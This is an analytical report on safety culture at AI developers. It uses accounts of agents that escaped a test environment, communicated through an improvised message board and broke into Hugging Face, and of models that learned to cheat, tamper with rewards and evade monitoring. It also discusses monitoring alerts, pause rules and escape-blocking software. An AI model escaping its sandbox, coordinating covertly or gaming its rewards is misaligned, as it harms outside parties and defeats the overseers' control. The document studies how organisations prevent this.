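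If the anonymous accounts are accurate, the testers knew what to do and wanted to do it properly. They lacked time, which counts as opportunity in the COM-B model, and only the leaders who had set the launch date could give them more. The party invitations implied that the launch would go ahead whatever the tests found, and Edgar Schein thought staff learn from signals of this kind.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

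In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Other developers also weakened their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute still ranked Anthropic first that summer, but gave it only a C+.

Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pledge shows that a company's leaders can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, even at a developer known for its concern about safety. It doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers had become less careful. Two months later, the company stopped all changes to part of its training system for about a month because its checks could not keep up. Someone who judged Anthropic's culture from the pledge alone would have missed this, and could also overlook carelessness at a developer that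 keeps its pledge on paper.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff traced the alarm to agents using the message board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

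OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents overloaded a shared service. The security team repaired the service and the evaluations resumed. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later.

Some OpenAI staff therefore had information that the people running the response lacked. The case also makes everyday behaviour harder to separate from high-level decisions, because stopping one evaluation looks like a routine matter for whoever is on call, yet the choice may have had larger consequences than many release decisions. A safety-culture programme that reached only executives would have missed the people who made this choice.

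OpenAI has not published enough about the on-call staff's reasoning for outsiders to tell what the case reveals about culture. The staff may not have understood what they were seeing, in which case training could have helped. They may have had no rule about when to stop an evaluation. Or they may have expected a delay to annoy their managers, in which case someone should have tried to change the managers' attitude to delays.

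OpenAI's main remedy is a rule for the most severe alerts. The company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is close to the IAEA's principle that people should establish that an action is safe before they proceed. The rule also makes stopping easier for a junior engineer, who can point to it if a research lead complains about the delay. But it covers only problems that trigger an alert, so an engineer who notices something odd herself still has to decide whether to mention it.

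### Did the investigations look for organisational causes?

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an incident that led the company to promise changes to its safety practice. According to the report, the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it could require experts from several teams. OpenAI promised to specify which teams must respond to such incidents, who may pause an activity and who must approve a restart. It was still examining the "process and operating practices" that had shaped its response.

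These are causes in the organisation's structure, such as unclear responsibilities and information that went to the wrong place. The reports discuss in much more detail how training had rewarded models for cheating. They don't discuss whether deadlines discouraged staff from stopping the evaluation, or whether anyone had raised a concern and been ignored. These things may not have happened, but an investigator would have to ask about them.

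*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside their scope. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its choices in drafting the report.

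METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents, but it is mainly interested in causes related to how developers train and deploy their models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, so they could also ask about pressure and ignored warnings. After the Boeing door accident, by contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how the company had trained and supervised its workers. No public body appears to have published a similar examination of an AI developer.

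Anthropic also had incidents, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to flaws in its models and a failure of operational security. In tests that outside partners ran, the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence and generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident, rather than Anthropic's monitoring or staff, prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its records two days later.

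Anthropic also describes problems with how it trains models. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for succeeding at practice tasks, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. In some cases, automated monitors flagged a faulty task and human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warning. The company responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. It has not explained why the reviewers made these mistakes. They might have been badly trained, short of time or tired of false alarms, and each cause would need a different programme.

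### Pauses, a freeze and 150 engineers

After the July incidents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to work on security, safety and alignment (making models follow human intentions) and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It paused training again in September after further incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

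Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier practice tasks for several weeks. Before the tests resumed, it built software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles the automatic pause in the earlier example of an engineer whose agent leaves its permitted scope.

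Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff began in April, before the July incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers also left their usual projects. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

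The month-long freeze on training tasks also began in April. During the freeze, Anthropic asked the people who had built the tasks to test and repair them, and it flagged over 10% of the tasks in use. No task could return to training until it had passed a new review.

These episodes are good evidence of what leaders can do. The company changed the jobs of 150 product engineers, so nobody had to persuade each of them to care more about security. The freeze gave staff time to fix their tasks, which a course on careful work could not have done. But specialists saw the need first, so the leaders' power was useful partly because they listened to the security team.

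Reassigning many people helps only with the problems that someone has thought to assign. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners, and that is where the July incidents took place.

Anthropic later tested part of the technical reasoning behind the freeze. It deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, and in simulations the model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree, so removing faulty tasks was probably worthwhile. The experiment didn't test whether the freeze made staff design better tasks afterwards, which is what a change in culture would involve.

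It is less clear who at OpenAI decided on its pauses, or who would decide next time. Since the incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to release. But it writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's safety committee. Stelling and colleagues had criticised such noncommittal wording in companies' frameworks. It is also disputed whether the team that assesses the worst risks still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI insists it remains.

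### Did the staff letter cause the pauses?

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed.

Fortune links the letter and the incidents to the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training, but the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents. OpenAI might well have paused without the letter. It had just lost control of its own agents, and it attributes its new safeguards to that incident and to the abilities of its next model. Its executives may also have worried about legal trouble, since state attorneys general were asking the company to preserve documents and Alabama's had sent it a subpoena by late August.

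Anthropic reports that members of its senior leadership signed the letter, along with many employees. The letter may have given these executives support for something they already wanted, or made it easier to defend a delay to investors. The OpenAI staff who signed also had less bargaining power than staff did in 2023, because they were a much smaller share of the company's workforce and did not threaten to leave.

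The letter is some evidence about culture, because hundreds of people at one company signed a request that their industry slow down. But staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen it, so an anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence.

A resignation may also have had some influence. In September, a researcher left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the warning drew the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Within days, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators more access to its models and records, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The timing suggests a connection, but both companies were under pressure from several sources by then.

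### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying it never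 dismisses anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence, but the dismissals could damage psychological safety either way. The three report that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and no longer know which contacts with outside researchers are allowed. If OpenAI is right about the breach, staff who have seen only rumours may still conclude that it is safer to say less. Korbak and colleagues ask for a clear rule on what employees may share with outsiders, which would help in either case.

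Their account of how colleagues feel is weak evidence, because they had just lost their jobs and the people who contacted them afterwards were probably the most worried. No before-and-after climate survey is public, although this is one of the few situations at an AI developer where one would be easy to interpret, at least if staff believed it was anonymous.

The case illustrates that a company can remove its safety staff much more easily than they can stop a risky project.

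### What outside assessors may hear from staff

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may study models, code and training data, and talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. This gives outsiders more opportunity to notice problems in OpenAI's culture, though the agreements concern the models rather than the staff.

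The rules limit what embedded assessors can publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on discussions with employees. Apollo says it can't publish information from such a discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her research lead had dismissed two warnings in a meeting, and no document proved it, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

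OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some rule of this kind, because a single employee could be mistaken or reveal trade secrets. But much of the evidence about culture comes from what people say in private. In his commentary on the agreements, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

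### Culture as an accusation

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, broke its internal policies, and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

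No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, objected that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This is a fair objection to blaming OpenAI's culture in particular, because Anthropic's agents also broke into real systems. The cause may be the technology, competitive pressure on the whole industry, or a cultural weakness that several companies share.

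David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks and left after more than three years, also blames culture. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and that new rules alone would not make it careful enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

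Robinson knew the company well, but he is one person, and colleagues who stayed may see it differently. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but left because everything moved so fast that this was nearly impossible. His experience is relevant to whom a programme should target, because if a senior safety employee could not slow the pace, a course for junior engineers probably couldn't either.

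### Whom do the rules ask developers to reach?

Governments have begun to ask developers for some of the things that a safety-culture programme would provide. Three sets of rules approach different people.

| Rules | People they mainly concern | What they ask for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Measure 8.3 (2025) | Staff who manage the gravest risks, leaders, and to some extent all staff | A "healthy risk culture", with leaders who explain the safety framework, room to challenge decisions, and suitable incentives | Voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with EU law |
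| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Protection from retaliation and, at large developers, an anonymous internal reporting channel | Binding |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Directors and senior management | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

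The EU measure comes closest to a safety-culture programme. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so, reporting channels that staff use, and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. The surveys are only an example, so a company can sign the code without running one, and a company that does run one need not publish the results. Under a neighbouring measure, companies are expected to define who is responsible for managing risks at each level, a little like the UK's regime for senior bankers.

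SB 53 protects a much narrower group of people. A product engineer who notices a dangerous fault may fall outside its protection because managing such risks is not her job, though other California laws may still protect her if she reports a legal violation. This restriction matters because the first person to notice a problem is often not a safety specialist. SB 53 also requires large developers to tell their officers and directors regularly about the reports they receive.

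The accord focuses more on the people at the top of the company. A board committee can help if it has the authority to stop a project and learns about problems in time. OpenAI already had such a committee in July 2026. The late-May warning had not reached the leaders who handled the incident on July 5, so it probably had not reached the directors either.

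## Do findings from hospitals, factories and airlines apply to AI developers?

Many proposals for making AI developers safer borrow from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research that draws on nuclear and aviation regulation, and describes the researchers as fairly optimistic that proven methods will work for AI with some adaptation. Tom's Hardware reports that David Robinson also wants AI developers to rely on safety experts from those fields.

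Nearly all the evidence about safety-culture programmes comes from workplaces such as hospitals, factories and railways, so AI developers would have to rely on findings from other industries. Some of these findings should apply to them, since their engineers also fear their bosses and rush before deadlines. But AI development also differs from these jobs in ways that could make a programme proven elsewhere fail.

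### Why caution is harder to learn

Safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks. Everyone on a building site knows that a fall from the roof can kill. At an AI developer, one engineer may fear that a future model will escape human control, a second may worry mainly about criminals misusing it, and a third may think both are exaggerating. If their manager tells them to put safety first, they will do different things.

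People also learn caution from hazards they meet often or that have hurt them. A nurse who throws a needle away carelessly may prick herself the same day. The worst harms from AI are rare or have not yet happened, and most would fall on people outside the company that developed it.

Hospitals and airlines reinforce safe habits with routines such as checklists and drills, which suit hazards that people already understand. A checklist is harder to write for an ability that no model has had before. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation standards require flight-critical software to produce consistent results. An AI agent can complete a task safely nine times and behave differently on the tenth, so passing a check is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for flight-critical software.

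AI developers also inherit norms from academia, where few researchers consider what harm their work could do, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Companies rarely hire people for their interest in safety culture, so new staff tend to bring these norms with them. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people whose work involved possible harms from AI systems. One said that colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

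Developers could routinely look for risks before they cause harm, using structured risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This routine could build habits, as checklists do in other industries. Leaders would also have to be persuaded to give safety real priority, because audits achieve little at a company that doesn't care about the results.

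Martelaro and colleagues heard about several ways this can go wrong. One company liked the thinking behind an interviewee's hazard analysis method but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about one might make them liable. Another company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened, so a warning that prevented the failure earned nothing. Only eight of the 37 people approached took part, partly because the subject is sensitive, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

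Some of the obstacles have become smaller since then. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to do things like escape a test environment or evade monitoring (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). Catastrophes remain rare, but engineers now have many smaller failures to learn from. An engineer who finds an escape attempt in her own logs can see that it needs fixing, whatever she believes about the distant future. But if she finds one every week and nothing bad happens, she may stop worrying about them.

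### No tested programmes for questioning and deciding

Beckel and colleagues found no programme for two of the IAEA's ten traits, questioning attitude and decision-making. An AI developer would need both if, for example, a new model scored just below the developer's limit on a test for dangerous abilities. Someone would have to ask whether the test was hard enough, and executives would have to decide whether the remaining doubt justified a delay. The FAA review does not show how a company can improve either trait.

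The gap may partly come from how the researchers chose and sorted the studies. They assigned each programme to a trait, but a programme they classed under communication might also have made staff more questioning. They also included only programmes meant to change safety outcomes, which excluded general research on how groups make decisions.

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes some of that research. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Experiments with devil's advocates are less encouraging, because objections have limited effect when the group knows that someone is raising them only as part of an assigned role. A developer would therefore probably gain more from inviting a researcher who really doubts a model to the release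 meeting than from appointing an official sceptic. This is an inference from experiments on teams in general, none of which tested release decisions.

The closest source Beckel and colleagues offered on questioning attitude was a 2012 paper by Hardy, which summarised eight accidents and incidents involving software and cybersecurity. Hardy advised managers not to oversimplify the causes of hazards or play down uncertainty, and to discuss what their tests could not show. This is good advice for anyone reading an AI model's test results. But Hardy drew it from past failures, which don't show whether managers who receive it make safer decisions.

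### Do competition and pay outweigh culture?

Airlines and nuclear operators know that a serious accident can stop their business. An AI developer may expect to lose more by launching late than by launching carelessly, and staff who own shares gain if the company grows quickly. Some people therefore argue that safety culture is a distraction. They say that even if a course made every employee care more about safety, the company would still race so that rivals don't overtake it.

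Kroll and colleagues partly agree. They argue that even well-designed practices fail when the market rewards speed, and that regulation or other outside pressure must then penalise careless companies. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where risk staff found in a stress test that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank's bond portfolio. The risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

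The risk staff had looked for problems and found them, which is what a safety course would have taught them to do. But Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended in disaster. Other banks may have ignored similar warnings and survived, or listened to them and never made the news, so these cases can't show how often banks put profit ahead of warnings.

The main reply to the objection is that culture determines what people do with rules. Car companies have cheated on emissions tests, and fraudulent firms undergo audits too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, argues that no set of rules can stop people who are determined to get round them. One consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer employees. A regulator could make such an organisation produce more analyses, but would find it harder to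 make anyone act on them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors check whether a developer has safety policies and whether it searches for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. Auditors would find little about this search in the companies' own documents. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of twelve developers' frameworks at 10% or less for risk culture.

Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of behaviour. Competition most influences the few decisions that could lose a company its lead, such as whether to delay a release by three months. Culture has more influence on the many small choices that no rule covers, such as whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result. The factories Zohar studied were also businesses, and their supervisors still changed how they acted. However, an AI developer might lose first place by being cautious,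 while a factory might lose minutes of production.

Competition can also be changed. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that cooperation between companies has been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. If rivals all adopt the same precaution, none of them falls behind by taking it. Nuclear operators had a strong reason to cooperate because they recognised that their industry's survival depended on safety. Kroll and colleagues think that AI companies recognise this about their own industry unevenly at best. Researchers can also put some pressure on companies, because the most sought-after ones can choose employers they consider serious about safety.

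### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues see culture as norms and meanings that grow out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and they warn against treating it as something a company can install. Their warning draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture as an operating system.

Mowshowitz's impressions of Anthropic fit this view. He thinks the company works hard on its safety culture, and its technical staff seem to him to feel more responsibility than those at other developers. But he has also met people at Anthropic who don't share this sense of responsibility and assume the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. He is only one commentator, and the people he talks to may not be typical.

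Kroll and colleagues accept that team training can make work substantially safer when it helps people overcome rigid hierarchy and develop a shared understanding of what a system is doing. But they stress that permission to raise concerns is worth little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that it was dangerous to launch in such cold weather, but they couldn't stop the launch.

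Site reliability engineering, which technology companies already use to keep online services running, may be a better model. Its main tool is an error budget. If a company decides that a service must work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If faults use up those minutes, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but the culture discourages them from doing so, and they have to go through a review of what happened.

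Like OpenAI's rule for severe alerts, the budget means that engineers don't have to argue for each delay from scratch. Kroll and colleagues note that this took political effort, because leaders first had to commit to reliability over faster launches. An AI developer could decide in advance that three unexplained escapes from test environments in a month will halt certain training runs. Such a programme changes who has authority and what counts as a good reason to stop, which may then change staff attitudes.

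Preventing outages is only partly comparable to preventing harm from AI models. An outage costs the company money immediately, so leaders have a business reason to prevent it, while the harm from an unsafe model may fall on others. An error budget also allows a certain number of failures, which makes no sense for a disaster nobody could recover from.

The warning that culture is not an instrument is useful against overconfident promises, but it is hard to test because a sceptic can always reply that a programme improved behaviour without changing the deeper culture. Still, Zohar and Polachek's randomised trial found that two short feedback sessions with each supervisor led to better safety audit results. If a company's staff work carefully, it may not need to know whether its culture has changed.

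### Learning from organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability organisations run complex, dangerous systems with very few accidents. The original research looked at a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. In their book *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute this record to five habits. These organisations study small failures and near misses, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to daily operations. They keep resources free to recover from trouble, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

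Raymond Arnold makes a tentative case for learning from such organisations in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks that tracking failures, auditing one's own practices and avoiding oversimplification would be useful at a company whose models are dangerous to run. Before the Columbia disaster, for example, NASA staff oversimplified damage to the shuttle by classing it as a "tile problem" that maintenance could deal with, and so took it less seriously.

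Arnold spent about ten hours on the subject and has doubts of his own. The book recommends changes but doesn't report that anyone had tried them successfully. He also finds it hard to believe a later report that serious safety events in hospitals fell to zero over nine years after a set of such changes. An event counted only if care fell short of the accepted standard and caused more than minor harm, so the total depended on how staff applied the standard and whether they reported events.

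He also points out that hospitals and power plants get quick feedback, because people repeat similar tasks and mistakes tend to cause trouble soon. AI research may be more like designing new aircraft than landing them on a carrier, but he had not found good studies of how aircraft designers work. Letting experts decide is also awkward, because the people who are best at designing AI models may not be those who think most carefully about the models' dangers.

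*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses these general principles to propose rules for researchers, such as documenting specific things, trying to break a system, and using several layers of checks. These rules give researchers more specific guidance than advice to be preoccupied with failure, but they have not been tested as a programme.

One airline practice, the Line Operations Safety Audit, might need less adaptation. Trained colleagues watch crews at work and record threats, errors and examples of good practice, without naming or punishing anyone. Beckel and colleagues call these audits a great success, though they don't compare airlines that use them with airlines that don't. At an AI developer, a trained engineer could read the records of another team's ordinary test runs in the same way. She would see things that no alarm had caught, including checks that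 people carry out well.

### When borrowed practices become rituals

Critics expect most of these practices to fail at AI developers, and some to do harm. Checklists work in aviation and medicine because people there understand the job well enough to know which steps matter. If a developer copies an expensive practice that doesn't fit its work, staff will learn to follow it without taking it seriously. They may then start breaking rules and, when nothing bad happens, come to see this as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, called this the normalisation of deviance.

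People can ignore even sensible rules. According to one second-hand account, scientists in a high-security laboratory that handled the COVID-19 virus put off replacing the filters or batteries in their protective suits when a warning came on, even though they had trained for about a month and passed a safety exam. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a developer shouldn't count on an exam and an obvious danger to keep people careful for years.

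The objection is strongest for rules that staff never see put to use. AI developers have an advantage here because they can easily stage many failures. A security team could leave a fake password where an AI agent will find it, then see whether the on-call engineers stop the run. Technology companies already cause faults in working systems on purpose to practise recovering from them, a method called chaos engineering. Such drills would also show which rules people ignore, and the company could drop any of these that serve no purpose, so that staff have more reason to respect the rest.

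Some of the critics also accept that lessons about hierarchy apply to AI developers. Airline accident investigators have repeatedly found that a captain made a mistake and the rest of the crew were too timid to point it out. AI workers may have a similar problem. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad group, so the result may not apply to the companies that train the most capable models.

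Training people to speak up may help least in the teams that most need it. Beckel and colleagues describe a communication programme for health-care teams that produced no overall change in communication or psychological safety. Communication improved only in teams that had felt safer to begin with.

### When AI agents do the work

Most of the studies concern work that employees do themselves, but AI agents now do a growing share of such work at AI developers. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work and people still supervised it. Even so, a programme that teaches engineers to write code carefully would now affect only a small part of the code.

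An agent's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and the systems it can access. The staff who configure agents therefore have unusual influence, because one careless permission can affect thousands of runs. They are a little like the hospital managers who chose safer needles for everyone. They are also few enough for a company to train them well and check their work.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests organising the agents themselves partly on the principles of high-reliability organisations. For instance, one agent could check another's work for signs of failure. This may reduce ordinary errors, but good teamwork does not protect against agents pursuing the wrong goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were already sharing information with one another.

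People who supervise agents have a different problem, because humans are generally poor backups for automation. People who aren't actively in control tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed.

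An engineer who once wrote 200 lines of code a day might now have to approve 2,000 that an agent wrote. A course on careful reading won't give her the time to do it. Her research lead can limit how much she has to approve, or judge her by the faults she finds instead of the number of lines she approves. Otherwise, she may get the blame for an error that nobody in her position could have caught.

Someone must also decide whether agents may work unsupervised, use real systems or restart after an alarm. The Hugging Face attack showed how much can depend on these decisions, so a programme should include the people who make them, whatever their rank.

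If most engineers now direct AI agents, most of them have become supervisors of a kind, and safety-culture programmes still have to reach them, so the number of people to target has not necessarily fallen. The company may also have fewer people who would notice problems. An engineer who ran a test herself could feel uneasy about the result and mention it to a colleague, but an odd result from an agent's test may sit in a log that nobody opens. And if agents can do more of the research, staff who threaten to resign over safety may have less bargaining power than OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

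### Which findings transfer?

None of the studies in the table took place at an AI developer, so the ratings are judgements about how similar the work is.

| Finding from elsewhere | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that removes a hazard works better than instruction | Well | Software can stop a run however busy the staff are. But an agent, unlike a needle, may find a way round it. |
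| Teaching facts alone changes little | Well | The phishing trial tested people working at computers, and AI staff are unlikely to be very different. |
| Staff judge priorities by how managers react when safety causes delay | Well | Launch dates compete with testing much as output competes with safety in a factory. |
| Feedback to line managers improves their teams' behaviour | Partly | Leads talk to their teams every day, but they can't easily see whether an engineer has thought hard about a strange result. |
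| Leaders' support makes speaking up easier | Partly | The fear of annoying a manager is similar, but AI staff disagree more about what is dangerous. |
| Observation by trained colleagues reveals risky habits | Partly | Records of test runs make it easy, but staff may see it as surveillance. |
| Checklists and drills build safe habits | Partly | They suit known problems, such as an agent leaving its permitted machines, better than new abilities. |
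| Executive visits help if leaders fix what they hear about | Partly | Executives can provide time and computing power, but the trials didn't examine release decisions. |
| A committed quarter of a group can change a norm | Poorly | Players in the naming game gained by matching one another, while careful testing costs time whatever colleagues do. |
| Falling accident numbers show that a programme works | Poorly | The worst harms are too rare to count, and reports of smaller incidents may rise as people become more careful. |

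## How could a developer test whom to target?

Findings from factories and hospitals can suggest whom an AI developer should train, but the developer would need its own experiment to test this. A large developer could run one on everyday behaviour by training different numbers of people in each of its dozens or hundreds of teams. It has only one board, so it would have to test a programme for directors in other ways.

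### Why assign teams rather than individuals?

A developer could train a random half of its engineers and compare them with the other half, but the untrained engineers may learn from their trained colleagues. Suppose engineers report 20% of the faults they notice, and a course raises this to 40%. If untrained engineers copy their trained colleagues and start to report 30%, the researchers will see a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20 and conclude that the course was half as effective as it was. Statisticians call this contamination, and Hemming and Taljaard (2023) explain in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that it predictably makes a programme look weaker than it is.

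The usual remedy for contamination is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole groups at random. Hemming and Taljaard recommend this only when necessary, because it takes more people and can introduce other biases. Contamination also doesn't always matter much. Results were very similar in 34 trials of extra care for depression, whether researchers assigned groups or individuals. But *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* cites trials of hip protectors that found large benefits when researchers assigned groups and mixed results when they assigned individuals.

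The case for assigning teams is stronger here because copying is part of what the developer wants to measure. If untrained engineers learn good habits from trained ones, the company can train fewer people. An experiment designed only to remove the effects of copying can't show how many fewer people the company could train.

A team should probably be everyone who reports to one research lead, since a lead who changes her behaviour will affect all of them. But some habits will still spread between teams. In the Honduran village experiment, Airoldi and Christakis found that effects reached friends of friends. Teams that share an office or work on the same code may therefore have to count as one team.

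### How many teams would it take?

Teammates resemble each other, so researchers learn less from ten people in one team than from ten people in ten teams. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which is to multiply the number of people an ordinary trial would need by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

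Here m is the number of people in each team, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between teams rather than within them. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, because teammates are then no more alike than people on different teams. When ρ is 1, teammates all have the same outcome, so a team of ten provides only as much information as one person.

Suppose a developer has 60 teams of 10, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 600 people provide as much information as about 316 unrelated people. If the company trains half the teams, each arm of the trial has the equivalent of 158 people. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. By those standards, the smallest effect they could reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 158), or about 0.3 standard deviations. (The 2.8 is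 the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the normal-curve values for the two standards.) An effect of 0.3 would put the average trained engineer ahead of about 62% of untrained ones. The trial would probably miss anything much smaller, such as the 0.09 that Albarracín and colleagues reported for education about climate change.

Nobody knows what ρ is for teams at an AI developer. If it were 0.3, the same 600 people would count as only 162, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.44. ρ could easily be that high for safety climate, which team members share by definition. A developer could estimate ρ from a pilot, or from past records of which teams reported faults.

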